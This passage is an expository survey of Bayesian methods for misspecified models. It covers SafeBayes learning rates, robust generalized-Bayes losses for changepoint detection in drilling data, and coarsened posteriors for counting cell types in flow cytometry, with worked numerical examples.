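For the mixture in the table, the marginal likelihood criterion gives an average of 1.09, better than the closest candidate's 1.42, so it favours learning rates at which hypercompression happens. The same posterior has a SafeBayes score of 9.52. No set of weights can have a lower expected SafeBayes score than the closest candidate, because that score is an average of the candidates' expected losses, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. A posterior scores well only if it puts most of its mass on candidates that are nearly as good as the closest one.

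In the simulations, the marginal likelihood picked values of η near 1, which didn't improve the forecasts. In the laboratory example, learning η moved it towards 0, because there the likelihood raised to the power η was no longer a proper probability forecast. The same failure as in the simulations occurred in the ridge regression, where η affects the fitted coefficients exactly as a penalty of 1/η on large coefficients would, so η = 0.4 amounts to a penalty of 2.5. Empirical Bayes, a common way to set such a penalty, maximizes the marginal likelihood, and it shrank the coefficients far too little. Cross-validation, which tests a fit on observations left out of it, found a good η when Grünwald and van Ommen scored it by squared error and a very bad one when they scored it by log-loss.

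The mixability gap is the difference between the two scores for one observation. It averages 8.4 nats in the table. The gap is zero when all the candidates with posterior mass give the observation the same probability, and large when they disagree. Grünwald and van Ommen prove that a Bayesian who trusts the model should expect the gap to shrink like (log n)/n. The theorem applies only to a countable list of candidates whose probabilities for any outcome differ by at most a fixed factor, so it doesn't cover the regression. It still suggests treating a large total gap as a warning.

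The total matters because the gap at a single moment can be misleadingly small. With the fair coin and the candidates 0.4 and 0.6, the gap is tiny whenever the learner is nearly certain of one candidate, so someone who looked only at the final posterior would probably see nothing wrong. But each switch between the candidates adds to the total. The total grows like the square root of the number of tosses, according to a heuristic argument that Grünwald and van Ommen give for a similar pair.

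### What a learning rate of 0.4 does

With 100 points in the polynomial example, SafeBayes picks η of about 0.4, and the fitted curve stays close to zero. On most runs of the main experiment with up to 50 inputs, it also picks about 0.4 after 100 observations. It soon settles on the right four inputs. It needs about twice as many observations to reach a given squared error as in the control runs, about what one would expect when half the points carry almost no information. In the control runs, it does slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

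The problem here is the centre of the posterior, and a smaller η moves it by giving the prior more influence. Corrections to interval width based on the sandwich covariance wouldn't have achieved this, since Müller's version leaves the centre where it is.

There is also a more formal explanation of why slower learning works, which Grünwald and van Ommen added in the published version. For each candidate, take the true density of the data and multiply it by

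(the candidate's density / the closest candidate's density)^η.

For the closest candidate the ratio is 1, so the result is the true distribution. For the others, the result can be treated as a distribution if its total probability is at most 1, with any missing probability assigned to an event that never occurs. If every candidate meets this condition, the power posterior is identical to the ordinary posterior for a new model that contains the true distribution, so standard convergence theorems for correct models apply.

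For the fair coin with candidates 0.3 and 0.6, the condition holds for η up to 0.34. In the regression, it holds up to 0.5 if one compares only candidates that have the closest candidate's variance but different slopes (own calculation). This agrees with the simulations, where the total mixability gap rises sharply at about 0.5. A rate of 0.5 would also give intervals for the slopes the right width. With η below 1, the posterior needs roughly 1/η times as much data to concentrate.

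SafeBayes has a second version, which scores the single forecast made from the posterior averages of the parameters. In the ridge experiments it had lower squared error than the first version, but its estimate of that error was too high, and the first version's estimate was more accurate. Grünwald and van Ommen consider underconfidence a lesser fault than overconfidence. In both versions the chosen η depends on the order of the data, even when the order is arbitrary.

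SafeBayes brings the learner back to the closest candidate model, but that model still has faults. Its constant variance is right on average but is half the true value at the noisy points. At those points, the model assigns a probability of 0.27% to an error larger than three of its standard deviations, while the true probability is 3.4%, about 13 times higher (own calculation). SafeBayes therefore fixes the regression line but still understates the risk of large errors at the noisy points. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in the supplementary material to their 2017 paper that SafeBayes can't solve every problem of misspecification.

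### Guarantees, and evidence from real data

Grünwald had introduced SafeBayes in 2012, in *The safe Bayesian*, with a guarantee about the average of all the posteriors computed along the way, not the final posterior. As data accumulate, the average's mass on candidates whose KL divergence exceeds the closest candidate's by some fixed amount, however small, goes to zero with probability one. The proof needs enough prior mass near the closest candidate and a fixed limit on the ratio between any two candidates' densities.

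Normal distributions with different means violate the limit on density ratios, so the guarantee doesn't cover the regression in which SafeBayes did well. Grünwald and van Ommen expected that later work could remove this condition, and suspected that the averaging was needed only because of how the proof worked. In their simulations, averaging the SafeBayes posteriors made the results smoother but not consistently better.

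*Safe-Bayesian generalized linear regression* (De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2020) extended the theory to generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. It showed that for suitable learning rates other than 1, the power posterior concentrates around the best approximation in the model, even if the noise assumption is badly wrong. The true distribution must have exponential tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast. Normal noise satisfies this condition, but data with frequent extreme outliers may not.

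A better noise model might remove the whole difficulty, and Grünwald and van Ommen concede that anyone who plotted their data would probably choose one. They worry that milder versions of the problem occur in real data and are harder to see. The effect persists at a smaller scale when the easy points have a little noise of their own, so it at least doesn't depend on those points being identical.

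The early evidence from real data was mixed. Jansen (2013) tried a hybrid of two SafeBayes versions on several data sets, and ordinary Bayes did somewhat better on most of them. The hybrid also did poorly in Grünwald and van Ommen's own simulation, so Jansen's comparison was a weak test of SafeBayes. De Heide (2016) reported that SafeBayes did substantially better than ordinary Bayes on several real data sets, and the 2020 paper gives further examples.

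More recently, *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (Labarthe, 2026) adapted the method to networks, such as friendships in a karate club. The models place each member at a point in space and make links more likely between nearby points. Two people with a close friend in common must be fairly near each other, so the model predicts a link between them even if they have never met. Labarthe fitted six real networks in three kinds of space and tried learning rates from 0.1 to 1. The best rate was between 0.1 and 0.3 for all 18 combinations of network and space. In flat space, the chosen rates reduced log-loss by 15.6% and squared error by 11.6% on average, mostly by making wrong predictions less confident.

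These gains are good evidence that slower learning helps in such models, but weaker evidence that the mechanism is the same as in the regression. Labarthe's algorithm averages the predicted link probabilities before taking the logarithm, an order that rewards hypercompression. It still chose small rates, so the averaged forecasts at η = 1 must have been poor even in log-loss, whereas in the regression they were good. In ten of the 18 combinations, the best rate was the lowest one tried, so still lower rates may have done better. Some of the sampling runs also converged badly.

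Low learning rates alone don't show that a model is misspecified, though Labarthe also takes them as confirmation that the models are. In one ridge experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen drew the true coefficients from the prior, so both the model and the prior were right. SafeBayes still usually chose a rate of 1/2 or 1/4, and it lost little accuracy by doing so.

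## Drilling measurements with outliers: replacing the likelihood with another loss

The well-log data are 4,050 measurements of nuclear magnetic response from a borehole, which geologists use to work out the structure of the surrounding rock. The average reading jumps where one layer of sediment meets the next, and a program has to find these jumps. A few readings lie far from their neighbours even though the layer hasn't changed. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) attributes these outliers to short events in geological history, such as floods, earthquakes and volcanic activity. Researchers have usually deleted them before analysing the data, but nobody has time to do this when a program has to process the readings during drilling.

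Slower learning, the remedy used in SafeBayes, helps little here because it downweights good readings as much as bad ones. The robust methods for these data replace the log-loss with a loss that limits the influence of any single reading.

### What the outliers do to ordinary Bayes

Adams and MacKay introduced the standard program in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007), and Fearnhead and Liu developed it independently. The program tracks the run length, which is the number of readings since the last change. With each new reading, the run length either grows by one or returns to zero. For every possible run length, the program computes a posterior for the current layer from only the readings in that run, and uses it to forecast the next reading. It then applies Bayes' rule to give more probability to the run lengths with more accurate forecasts. Adams and MacKay modelled the readings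 in each layer as normal and chose a prior with a change about every 250 readings.

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (*Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, 2018) ran the standard program with the outliers left in. The most probable run length fell to zero 145 times, each time signalling a change, and more than 90% of these signals were false. A more careful method that looks for the most probable set of changes overall still labelled eight outliers as new layers, and these made up more than 40% of the changes it detected. Their robust version labelled no outliers as new layers, and its squared forecast error was 10% lower.

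A short calculation shows why an outlier so easily makes the standard program report a new layer. Suppose readings in the current layer scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast for an unknown new layer is normal with the same centre and a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 5 then has a density of 0.0000015 under the current layer and 0.035 under a new one, which is about 24,000 times as high. The prior odds are 249 to 1 against a change, but after this reading they become 95 to 1 in favour (own calculation).

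Replacing the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one such as Student's t, the traditional remedy, helps surprisingly little with this problem. Heavier tails make an extreme reading more probable under both the current layer and a new one, and the program uses only the ratio of the two probabilities. In the simulations by Knoblauch and colleagues, Student's t models detected nearly the same changes as normal ones.

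Besides being sensitive to outliers, the usual model assumes a constant average within each layer. *Efficient Bayesian analysis of multiple changepoint models with dependence across segments* (2009) credits Fearnhead with observing that readings also vary locally within a layer, so such a model finds too many changes. Limiting the influence of single readings doesn't fix this.

### Log-loss has no ceiling

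Log-loss grows without limit as the density a candidate model assigns to an observation falls to zero. A single observation can therefore give a model that fits nearly all the data a higher total loss than a worse model.

The nine readings 8.6, 9.1, 9.4, 9.7, 10.0, 10.3, 10.6, 10.9 and 11.4 have a mean of 10. The model is normal with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, and the prior is flat. Adding a tenth reading of 20 moves the estimate from 10 to 11, because the move raises the total log-loss on the nine good readings by 4.5 nats but lowers it on the tenth by 9.5. The 95% interval runs from 10.4 to 11.6 and excludes the good readings' mean of 10. If somebody types 110 instead of 20, the estimate becomes 20, and the interval, no wider than before, contains none of the ten readings. Changing the learning rate would change the interval's width but leave its centre at 20 (own calculation).

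Still, a good argument for log-loss is that it is the only loss that is both proper and local. A loss is proper if a forecaster minimizes its expected value by reporting true beliefs, and local if it depends only on the probability given to what happened. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, accept this but suggest giving up locality, because they think many users would rather have a model that describes most of the data well than one that a few outliers have distorted.

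### Updating with any loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker argue in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* that other losses, as well as a likelihood, can turn a prior into a posterior, so changing the loss need not be a makeshift. They start from a parameter defined as the value that minimizes an expected loss ℓ(θ, x). The median, for example, minimizes the expected absolute error |θ − x|. Someone with prior beliefs about the median must be able to update them after seeing data, even without a model for the data.

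They put ℓ in place of log-loss in the optimization that yields Bayes' rule, and keep the KL penalty so that the answer doesn't depend on how the data are batched. For updated weights q, one can rewrite the quantity to minimize:

(average over q of ℓ(θ, x)) + KL(q ‖ prior) = KL(q ‖ q\*) − log Z,

where q\*(θ) = prior(θ) × exp(−ℓ(θ, x)) / Z,

and Z is the constant that makes q\* sum to one. Since Z doesn't depend on q, the minimum is at q = q\*. The posterior is therefore the prior times exp(−loss), rescaled. This is generalized Bayes, and log-loss gives back Bayes' rule. The order of arrival makes no difference, because exp(−ℓ₁) × exp(−ℓ₂) = exp(−(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)).

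With a distance other than the KL divergence, the result can depend on whether observations are processed together or one at a time. Suppose two candidates start at probability 1/2, and each of two observations gives the second candidate 0.5 more loss than the first. With the KL divergence, the first candidate ends at 0.731 in both cases. If the penalty is instead half the sum of (q − prior)²/prior, it ends at 0.750 when the observations are processed together and at 0.742 when they are processed one at a time (own calculation).

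The argument restricts the form of the update but leaves the choice of loss open. This freedom can save a lot of modelling. For example, Bissiri and colleagues looked for genetic markers linked to the survival of 918 colon cancer patients. Their loss used only the order of the deaths, so they didn't have to model how the risk of death changes over time.

### A loss that levels off

For the well-log data, Knoblauch and colleagues used the loss that belongs to the β-divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that Basu and co-authors introduced in 1998. For an observation x and a candidate p,

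ℓ(θ, x) = −(1/β) p(x; θ)^β + (1/(1 + β)) ∫ p(z; θ)^(1+β) dz.

As β goes to zero, this becomes log-loss, apart from a constant. For larger β, the first term can't rise above zero, however improbable the observation is. The integral keeps the loss proper and stops the learner from lowering its loss with candidates that concentrate all their probability on a few points. It also makes the loss non-local, because the loss then depends on the density at unobserved values.

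The β-loss in effect multiplies each observation's ordinary pull on the estimate by its density raised to the power β. For the normal model with variance 1, the pull is proportional to (x − θ) × exp(−β(x − θ)²/2). It grows until x is 1/√β standard deviations from θ (two when β = 0.25), then shrinks towards zero. The table shows the estimate from the ten readings for different values of the tenth (own calculation).

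| Tenth reading | Log-loss | Absolute error | β-loss, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.20 | 10.15 | 10.17 |
| 13 | 10.30 | 10.15 | 10.15 |
| 15 | 10.50 | 10.15 | 10.03 |
| 20 | 11.00 | 10.15 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 20.00 | 10.15 | 10.00 |

With absolute error, an outlier has the same limited effect at any distance. With the β-loss, a distant outlier has almost none.

Knoblauch and colleagues apply the β-loss both to the posterior for each layer and to the run lengths. They prove that, under mild conditions, a single reading can never make a change more probable than no change. In the earlier example, with β = 0.15 for the run lengths, a reading of 5 multiplies the odds of a new layer by 28 instead of 24,000, which leaves them at about 9 to 1 against. Even the most misleading reading possible would multiply them by only about 60. If the next reading is also 5, however, the odds become about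 12 to 1 in favour of a change (own calculation), so the program still responds to lasting changes.

Financial data show the same pattern. In April 2013 somebody hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell 150 points within seconds and then recovered. Altamirano and colleagues report that the standard program found three changes that day and that theirs found none. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and prices stayed low, both programs found the change.

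### Making it fast enough

Using the β-loss is slow because its posterior has no simple formula, so the program has to approximate it again for every run length at every reading. On the well-log data this took up to half a second per reading, or as much as 34 minutes for the whole series (own calculation).

The program by Altamirano and colleagues found almost the same changes in about a tenth of the time. Its loss compares the slopes of the log-densities rather than the densities, and gives less weight to readings far from the typical value. For many common models, this loss is quadratic in the parameters, so a normal prior gives a normal posterior, which the program can update exactly with a little algebra.

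They also simulated ten series of 600 readings, with 2% outliers and six real changes. 91% of the changes their program flagged were real, compared with 60% for the standard program. It also found slightly more of the real changes, 88% against 83%. Robust methods can be slow to detect a change, and here the average delay was 1.6 readings instead of 1.1. Altamirano and colleagues conclude that robustness did not add to the delay, which is plausible given how much the delays varied, but ten series are too few to be sure.

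Two of their settings would need care during live drilling. They centred the weights using an estimate from the complete data set, which is available only after drilling ends, though they found that the choice of centre mattered little. They also set the learning rate by matching the ordinary posterior on the first readings, which works only if those readings contain few outliers.

### What a robust loss costs

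If the model is correct, ordinary Bayes makes the best use of the data, and a robust loss wastes some of it. To estimate a normal mean as precisely as log-loss does, the β-loss needs 6% more data at β = 0.25, 19% more at β = 0.5 and 54% more at β = 1 (own calculation).

The loss becomes harder to tune as the number of measurements per observation grows, because densities in many dimensions are tiny. With β = 0.05, the β-loss multiplies the pull of a typical normal reading by 0.93 in one dimension but by 0.13 in 29 dimensions. Lowering β to 0.005 raises the second figure to 0.81 (own calculation). Knoblauch and colleagues started from β = 0.05 for the well-log data and β = 0.005 for nitrogen oxide levels at 29 sites in London. In the London data, their program found a single change, at the introduction of the congestion charge in 2003, while over 90% of the changes found by the standard program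 were false.

The scale of the loss is also a problem. Doubling a loss doesn't change the best parameter, but it makes the posterior narrower. The size of the β-loss depends on the unit of measurement. If the laboratory records its readings in millimetres instead of metres, the β-loss with β = 0.25 shrinks by a factor of 5.6, and the posterior becomes 2.4 times as wide relative to the readings when the prior is weak. The same change only adds a constant to the log-loss, which doesn't affect the posterior (own calculation). Jewson and colleagues argued in 2018 that the β-loss needs no adjustment because it has a standard form, but Jewson says in his 2026 review that its scale does need calibrating. The rules for choosing a learning rate that widen overconfident intervals can also calibrate the scale.

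A loss that levels off also makes the prior more important. In the example with ten readings, a flat prior over the whole number line doesn't give a proper posterior under the β-loss, because the infinitely many candidates far from all the readings have nearly equal losses (own calculation). The learner may also need more data to move away from a prior centred in the wrong place.

The main drawback is that the learner may estimate a different quantity. When the model is wrong, different losses lead to different parameters even with unlimited data, whereas every proper loss leads to the true parameter when the model is correct. Suppose repair times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, so that many repairs are short and a few are long. An analyst fits the normal model with variance 1. With unlimited data, log-loss gives 1.00 hours, the β-loss with β = 0.25 gives 0.86,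 and absolute error gives the median, 0.69 (own calculation). The lower figures may describe a typical repair better, but a manager who uses them will budget too little. These two losses would also underestimate the average harm when harms are usually small and occasionally very large.

### An error or a rare danger

The outliers in the well-log data are mostly real events. Someone mapping sediment layers is right to ignore them, but someone estimating the risk of floods or earthquakes would be interested almost entirely in them. Under the β-loss, a reading's influence depends only on how improbable it is under the model, so it is the same for both purposes.

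Jewson and colleagues drew 1,000 readings, 99% from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1% from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 5. A normal model fitted with log-loss was too wide for the bulk of the readings, while the β-loss with β = 0.5 fitted the bulk well. If a reading above 5 means an accident, the true probability of an accident is 0.5%. The closest normal distribution in KL divergence gives 0.0025%, about 200 times too low. A normal distribution that fits only the bulk gives 0.00003%, about 17,000 times too low (own calculation).

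Their case for robust losses rests partly on a bound on how much a forecast's errors can harm decisions. If the forecast's probability for every event is within ε of the truth, and all outcomes have utilities between 0 and 1, then acting on the forecast instead of the truth lowers expected utility by at most 2ε. In the example, ε is at most 0.01, so the reduction is at most 0.02. That is negligible if the outcomes are all of a similar kind. But if 0 is a disaster and 1 is an ordinary day, the bound allows a reduction equivalent to an extra 2% chance of disaster.

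Jewson and colleagues themselves recommend keeping the KL divergence when the tails matter. This is sensible, but in the example, fitting with log-loss still understates the danger by a factor of 200, so the model has to change as well. A model with a second, wider component for rare readings would contain the true distribution. Knoblauch and colleagues object to modelling outliers this way because 1% of the observations can then inflate the forecast variance, but a wider forecast is an advantage for someone worried about accidents.

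Another option is to use the robust loss for the bulk of the readings and count the extreme ones separately. About five of the 1,000 readings would be above 5. With a count of five, the estimated probability of such a reading is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.16% to 1.2% (own calculation). This works only for dangers that have already occurred a few times.

Whether to act on a single extreme reading has to depend on the stakes. If 1% of readings are instrument errors that look dangerous and 0.1% are real dangers, an alarming reading has a 1 in 11 chance of being real. Ignoring it is better unless missing a danger is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm (own calculation). For most serious harms it is, so a safety check should respond to readings that a robust estimate would rightly discount.

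### Recent work on the quantity of interest

Jewson describes generalized Bayes as a new and fast-moving field. Some of the latest work starts from the quantity the user wants to know instead of from a general-purpose loss.

Alexopoulos and Demiris (2025), in *On robust Bayesian causal inference*, estimate the effects of policies such as California's tobacco control programme. They keep the log-loss, partly because other losses take much more computation. They choose the learning rate with a score for the causal effect alone, which adds the squared error of the estimated effect to a penalty for intervals that are too wide or that miss the effect. Because a state either has the programme or doesn't, nobody can observe the effect directly, and the score depends on a stand-in for it. A learning rate also can't single out bad observations, as the example with ten readings shows.

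In *Adaptive Nonparametric Perturbations of Parametric Models with Generalized Bayes*, Wu, Weinstein and colleagues (2026) estimate a feature of the true distribution while allowing for the possibility that the parametric model is wrong. They start with a fully Bayesian method that combines the parametric model with a flexible correction. This method learns quickly when the parametric model is nearly right and remains reliable when it isn't. But it requires a Bayes factor, a comparison of how well two models predict the data, which is hard to compute for such a flexible model. Their generalized Bayes version avoids this calculation and keeps both advantages. They used it to estimate the causal effects of gene expression from single-cell measurements.

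The chance of a reading above some danger level is also a feature of the true distribution, so a correction of this kind could in principle target it directly. The size of the correction would still have to be estimated from data, and if the data contain no readings above that level, the forecast would depend on the parametric model's tail or on the prior.

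## Counting cell types in blood samples: the coarsened posterior

A flow cytometer measures the cells in a blood sample one by one, typically taking 3 to 20 measurements of each of tens of thousands of cells. Cells of the same type have similar measurements, so they form a cluster, and biologists identify the types present by separating the clusters. Traditionally an expert does this by hand, which is slow and subjective. A mixture model can automate the work. It describes each cell type by a normal distribution and the whole sample by a weighted sum of these distributions. The learner has to infer how many distributions there are.

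Real cell populations aren't exactly normally distributed, so assuming normality distorts the count of cell types. Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, analysed samples from patients with blood or marrow transplants. In one sample of 23,377 cells, an expert identified three types, but the ordinary posterior typically had 13 clusters that each held more than 2% of the cells. The robust losses used for the drilling data would probably help little here, because the model fits the bulk of the cells poorly.

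### Why more cells mean more clusters

Bayes' rule does penalize complexity. For a model with t parameters, the log-probability of the data, averaged over the prior, is roughly

n × (average log-likelihood at the best fit) − (t/2) log n.

With four measurements per cell, each additional normal distribution adds 15 parameters: four means, ten variances and covariances, and a weight. For 23,377 cells, the penalty for these parameters is about 75 nats, so adding a cluster is worthwhile if it improves the fit by more than about 0.003 nats per cell (own calculation). The penalty grows like log n, where n is the number of cells, but the improvement in fit grows like n. With enough cells, even a tiny departure from the normal shape therefore justifies more clusters.

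In the regression that SafeBayes repaired, the candidate closest to the data was simple, but here it is a mixture with more clusters than there are cell types, so a learner that finds it still gets the number of cell types wrong.

### Conditioning on data that are close enough

Ordinary Bayes weighs each candidate by the probability that it would produce exactly the observed data. Miller and Dunson instead suppose that the model produced idealized data and that the observed data are a slightly distorted version of them. They weigh each candidate by the probability that data drawn from it would lie within some distance R of the observed data. The result is the coarsened posterior. Since the size of the distortion is unknown, they give R an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. A small α means the user expects a large misfit.

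The choice of distance determines which distortions the method tolerates. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another, makes the method robust to outliers. For the blood samples, Miller and Dunson use the KL divergence, which tolerates small changes in shape and leads to a simple formula.

The derivation starts from the fact that an exponential R exceeds a distance d with probability exp(−αd). A candidate's weight is therefore the average of

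exp( −α × KL(observed data ‖ simulated data) )

over data sets of size n simulated from that candidate. If n is much larger than α, the simulated data closely match the candidate's own distribution, and the weight is about exp(−α × KL(observed data ‖ candidate)). This KL divergence equals a constant minus the candidate's average log-likelihood, so the weight is proportional to the likelihood raised to the power α/n.

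In smaller samples, one also has to allow for chance variation in the simulated data. In a preprint with the same title, Miller and Dunson (2015) treat both sources of spread as normal curves, one with variance proportional to 1/n and the other with variance proportional to 1/α. Averaging one curve over the other adds the variances, so 1/(1/n + 1/α) takes the place of α. Dividing by n gives the learning rate

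η = α / (α + n).

The coarsened posterior is thus approximately a power posterior whose learning rate falls as data accumulate. The argument with normal curves is well founded when there are finitely many possible outcomes but only heuristic for continuous measurements. The 2019 paper proves that the approximation is good when n is either much larger or much smaller than α.

### A ceiling on the effective sample size

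Under this formula, n observations count as ηn = αn/(α + n). With α = 100, 10,000 observations count as about 99, and no amount of data counts as more than 100. The table compares this with a fixed learning rate of 1/4 and gives the half-width of the 95% interval for the laboratory's mean in the model with variance 1 (own calculation).

| Observations | Count as (α = 100) | Interval (α = 100) | Count as (η = 1/4) | Interval (η = 1/4) |
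|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | ±0.28 | 25 | ±0.39 |
| 1,000 | 91 | ±0.21 | 250 | ±0.12 |
| 10,000 | 99 | ±0.20 | 2,500 | ±0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 100 | ±0.20 | 250,000 | ±0.004 |

With a fixed rate, the posterior still concentrates as the sample grows, only more slowly. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) study how tempering affects forecasts in large samples, and they extend their results to rates η that shrink towards zero slowly enough that ηn keeps growing. They leave out coarsened posteriors because these never concentrate.

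The ceiling makes sense when the error is systematic. Suppose the laboratory's instrument reads 0.1 too high. With a fixed η, the interval eventually shrinks around the wrong value. An error of 0.1 corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, which suggests α = 200. The coarsened interval then never gets narrower than ±0.14, so in large samples it still contains the true mean (own calculation).

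The ceiling also prevents unlikely candidates from being ruled out, which matters for rare dangers and for a safety check that depends on retaining rival theories. In the accident example, where the true rate was 1 in 10,000, ordinary Bayes settled on the candidate whose rate was ten times too low. With α = 100 and equal priors, the odds between the low-rate and high-rate candidates stay near 1.05 to 1, and the forecast settles at about 1 in 2,000, five times too high. With α = 10,000, the odds reach 200 to 1 and the forecast is again too low, by a factor of nearly seven (own calculation). The learner therefore errs on the safe side only if α is small enough.

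The same ceiling gives the prior permanent influence. Without it, about 100 tosses in the coin example could overcome a prior of 1,000 to 1 against the candidate 0.6. With α = 100 and half the tosses heads, the data never shift the odds by more than a factor of about 800, so the learner stays with the worse candidate (own calculation).

Generalized Bayes was designed to give the same answer whether it updates on the data in batches or all at once, and coarsening also gives up this property. With α = 100, 10,000 observations count as 99 when processed together, 196 when split into two batches of 5,000, and 5,000 when split into a hundred batches of 100. The last split nearly removes the protection (own calculation). Miller and Dunson acknowledge the problem and point to Jeffrey conditionalization, a more general rule for updating on partial information. In practice, a system that learns continuously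 would have to recompute its posterior from all its data.

### The clusters after coarsening

Miller and Dunson first tested the method on simulated data with a known number of clusters, two in one experiment and four in the other. They distorted the true mixture at random, so that its components were no longer exactly normal, and drew samples of 200 to 20,000 observations. The ordinary posterior tended to add clusters as the samples grew. The coarsened posterior, with α = 800 for two clusters and α = 2,000 for four, strongly favoured the true number at every sample size, not counting clusters with less than 2% of the points.

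The 12 blood-sample data sets came with expert labels. The first six were used to choose α = 200, and the other six were used as a test. The F-measure in the table measures agreement with the expert. It compares each of the expert's populations with the cluster that matches it best, and it equals 1 if all of them match perfectly.

| Data set | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
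| Ordinary posterior | 0.532 | 0.478 | 0.619 | 0.453 | 0.542 | 0.585 |
| Coarsened posterior | 0.667 | 0.875 | 0.931 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.993 |

The average score rises from 0.53 to 0.91 (own calculation). In data set 10, the sample with 23,377 cells, the coarsened clusters match the expert's three types almost exactly. Miller and Dunson consider the results comparable to those of the best algorithms designed for flow cytometry. The improvement is large and consistent, but all six data sets come from one study, and the choice of α relied on expert labels from similar samples.

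With α = 200, the 23,377 cells count as only 198. By the same rough formula as before, another cluster now has to improve the fit by 0.2 nats per cell, about 60 times as much (own calculation). (Miller and Dunson ran a faster algorithm, whose results are similar but not identical to those of the power posterior.) The higher threshold removes the spurious clusters, but it could also remove a real but rare cell type. A type that makes up 1% of the sample has 234 cells, which now count as two. Missing it would lower the F-measure by at most 0.01, because the F-measure weights each type by its size (own calculation).

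### Choosing the expected misfit

If α is too large, the coarsened posterior behaves like the ordinary posterior and produces the same extra clusters. The learner tends to find too few clusters when α is too small, and its intervals are too wide. In data set 7, α = 200 seems to have been too small, since raising it to 500 increased the F-measure from 0.667 to 0.937. Any coarsening is a disadvantage if the model is exactly right.

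Sometimes the user can predict the size of the misfit. Miller and Dunson test whether a coin is fair when faults in the experiment might shift the share of heads by about 0.02. That shift is a KL divergence of about 0.0008 nats, so α = 1/0.0008 = 1,250. If 51% of 50,000 tosses are heads, the ordinary posterior gives the fair coin a probability of 0.8%, while the coarsened one gives it 96%, and more tosses barely change that. The method still detects large departures. If the share is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability falls to about 0.3% (own calculation, with equal prior odds and a uniform prior for the biased coin). As a rule of thumb, α should be the number of observations needed to notice a distortion small enough to ignore.

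Without such knowledge, Miller and Dunson plot how well the posterior fits the data against how complex it is, for many values of α. The fit often improves quickly at first, with little added complexity, and then levels off, and they choose α at the bend. For a million tosses with 51% heads, the bend is at about α = 2,500, but any value from 1,200 to 4,000 gives similar results. They used the same method on a time series in which each value depended on the previous four, with a small regular wave added. The ordinary posterior eventually favoured far more than four past values, while the coarsened one with α = 250 settled on four.

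Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, object that this search requires dozens of runs of a slow sampling algorithm. They found coarsening robust in many of their experiments, but point out that it has no formal guarantee of finding the right model and can fail in simple situations. Researchers still use the approach for similar counting problems. *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors*, for example, applies power posteriors to cancer data, where the number of processes that cause mutations is unknown.

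### Nearly identical models with opposite conclusions

Coarsening assumes that small errors in a model should have small effects. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows that ordinary Bayesian inference can violate this badly. It measures the difference between two models by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data are continuous and precise enough, then for most common models and any tolerance, however small, there are other models within that tolerance whose posterior estimates reach either end of the range that the original candidates allow. This holds for any number of observations. The proofs are in a longer companion paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013).

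In their simplest example, the task is to estimate the mean of a distribution from a single reading between 0 and 1. In the first model, a parameter θ with a uniform prior determines whether readings tend to be near 0 or near 1. The reading is 0.5, and the estimated mean is also 0.5. The second model is identical except in a narrow interval around 0.5, where every distribution with θ below 0.999 has only a billionth of the density it had in the first model.

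Narrowing the gap makes the two models as close as one likes, provided the reading is precise enough to fall within it. But under the second model, only candidates with θ of at least 0.999 give the reading a reasonable density, so their probability rises from 0.1% to about 99.9% (own calculation) and the estimated mean jumps to nearly 1. A mirror-image model gives an estimate near 0. This happens because Bayes' rule uses each candidate's density at exactly the observed point, and models separated by a small total variation can still have very different densities within a tiny interval.

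One objection is that an analyst has to see the reading before putting the gap in the right place. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst cases in this kind of sensitivity analysis always depend on the data, so the objection would rule out the whole analysis. Their reply is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't show that an analyst who chooses a model beforehand is likely to run into such a case.

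They also argue that learning requires some instability. In another example, every prior they allow gives a probability of at most 1/2 that a reading is above 3/4. If each candidate's probability for each reading can differ from a reference value by a factor of up to γ, the highest possible posterior probability after n readings is 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)). With γ = 1, the data can't distinguish between candidates, so the bound stays at 1/2. With γ = 1.01, it is 0.88 after 100 readings and almost exactly 1 after 1,000 (own calculation).

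### How far coarsening answers the challenge

Coarsening directly limits the part of the problem that grows with the sample. In the last example, the power posterior replaces n in the exponent with ηn, so with α = 100 the bound never exceeds 0.88. In a large data set, coarsening also reduces the effect of a single reading that falls into a gap. If one of 10,000 readings falls into a gap where the density is a billionth of the original, the ordinary odds change by a factor of a billion, but the coarsened odds change by a factor of only 1.2 (own calculation).

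However, the power posterior still uses densities at the observed points. With a single reading and α = 100, η is 0.99, so the original example hardly changes. If the density in the gap is zero, no positive learning rate helps, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

The full coarsened posterior can do better, because it depends on whether simulated data would lie close to the observed data, and the two models produce almost the same simulated data. This requires a distance that barely changes when a model has a narrow gap. With total variation as the distance, changing every candidate by at most ε changes the large-sample posterior odds by at most a factor of exp(2αε), which is 1.22 for α = 100 and ε = 0.001 (own calculation). The KL divergence gives no such bound, because it is infinite whenever a model assigns zero probability to a gap where readings can fall, however narrow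 the gap is.

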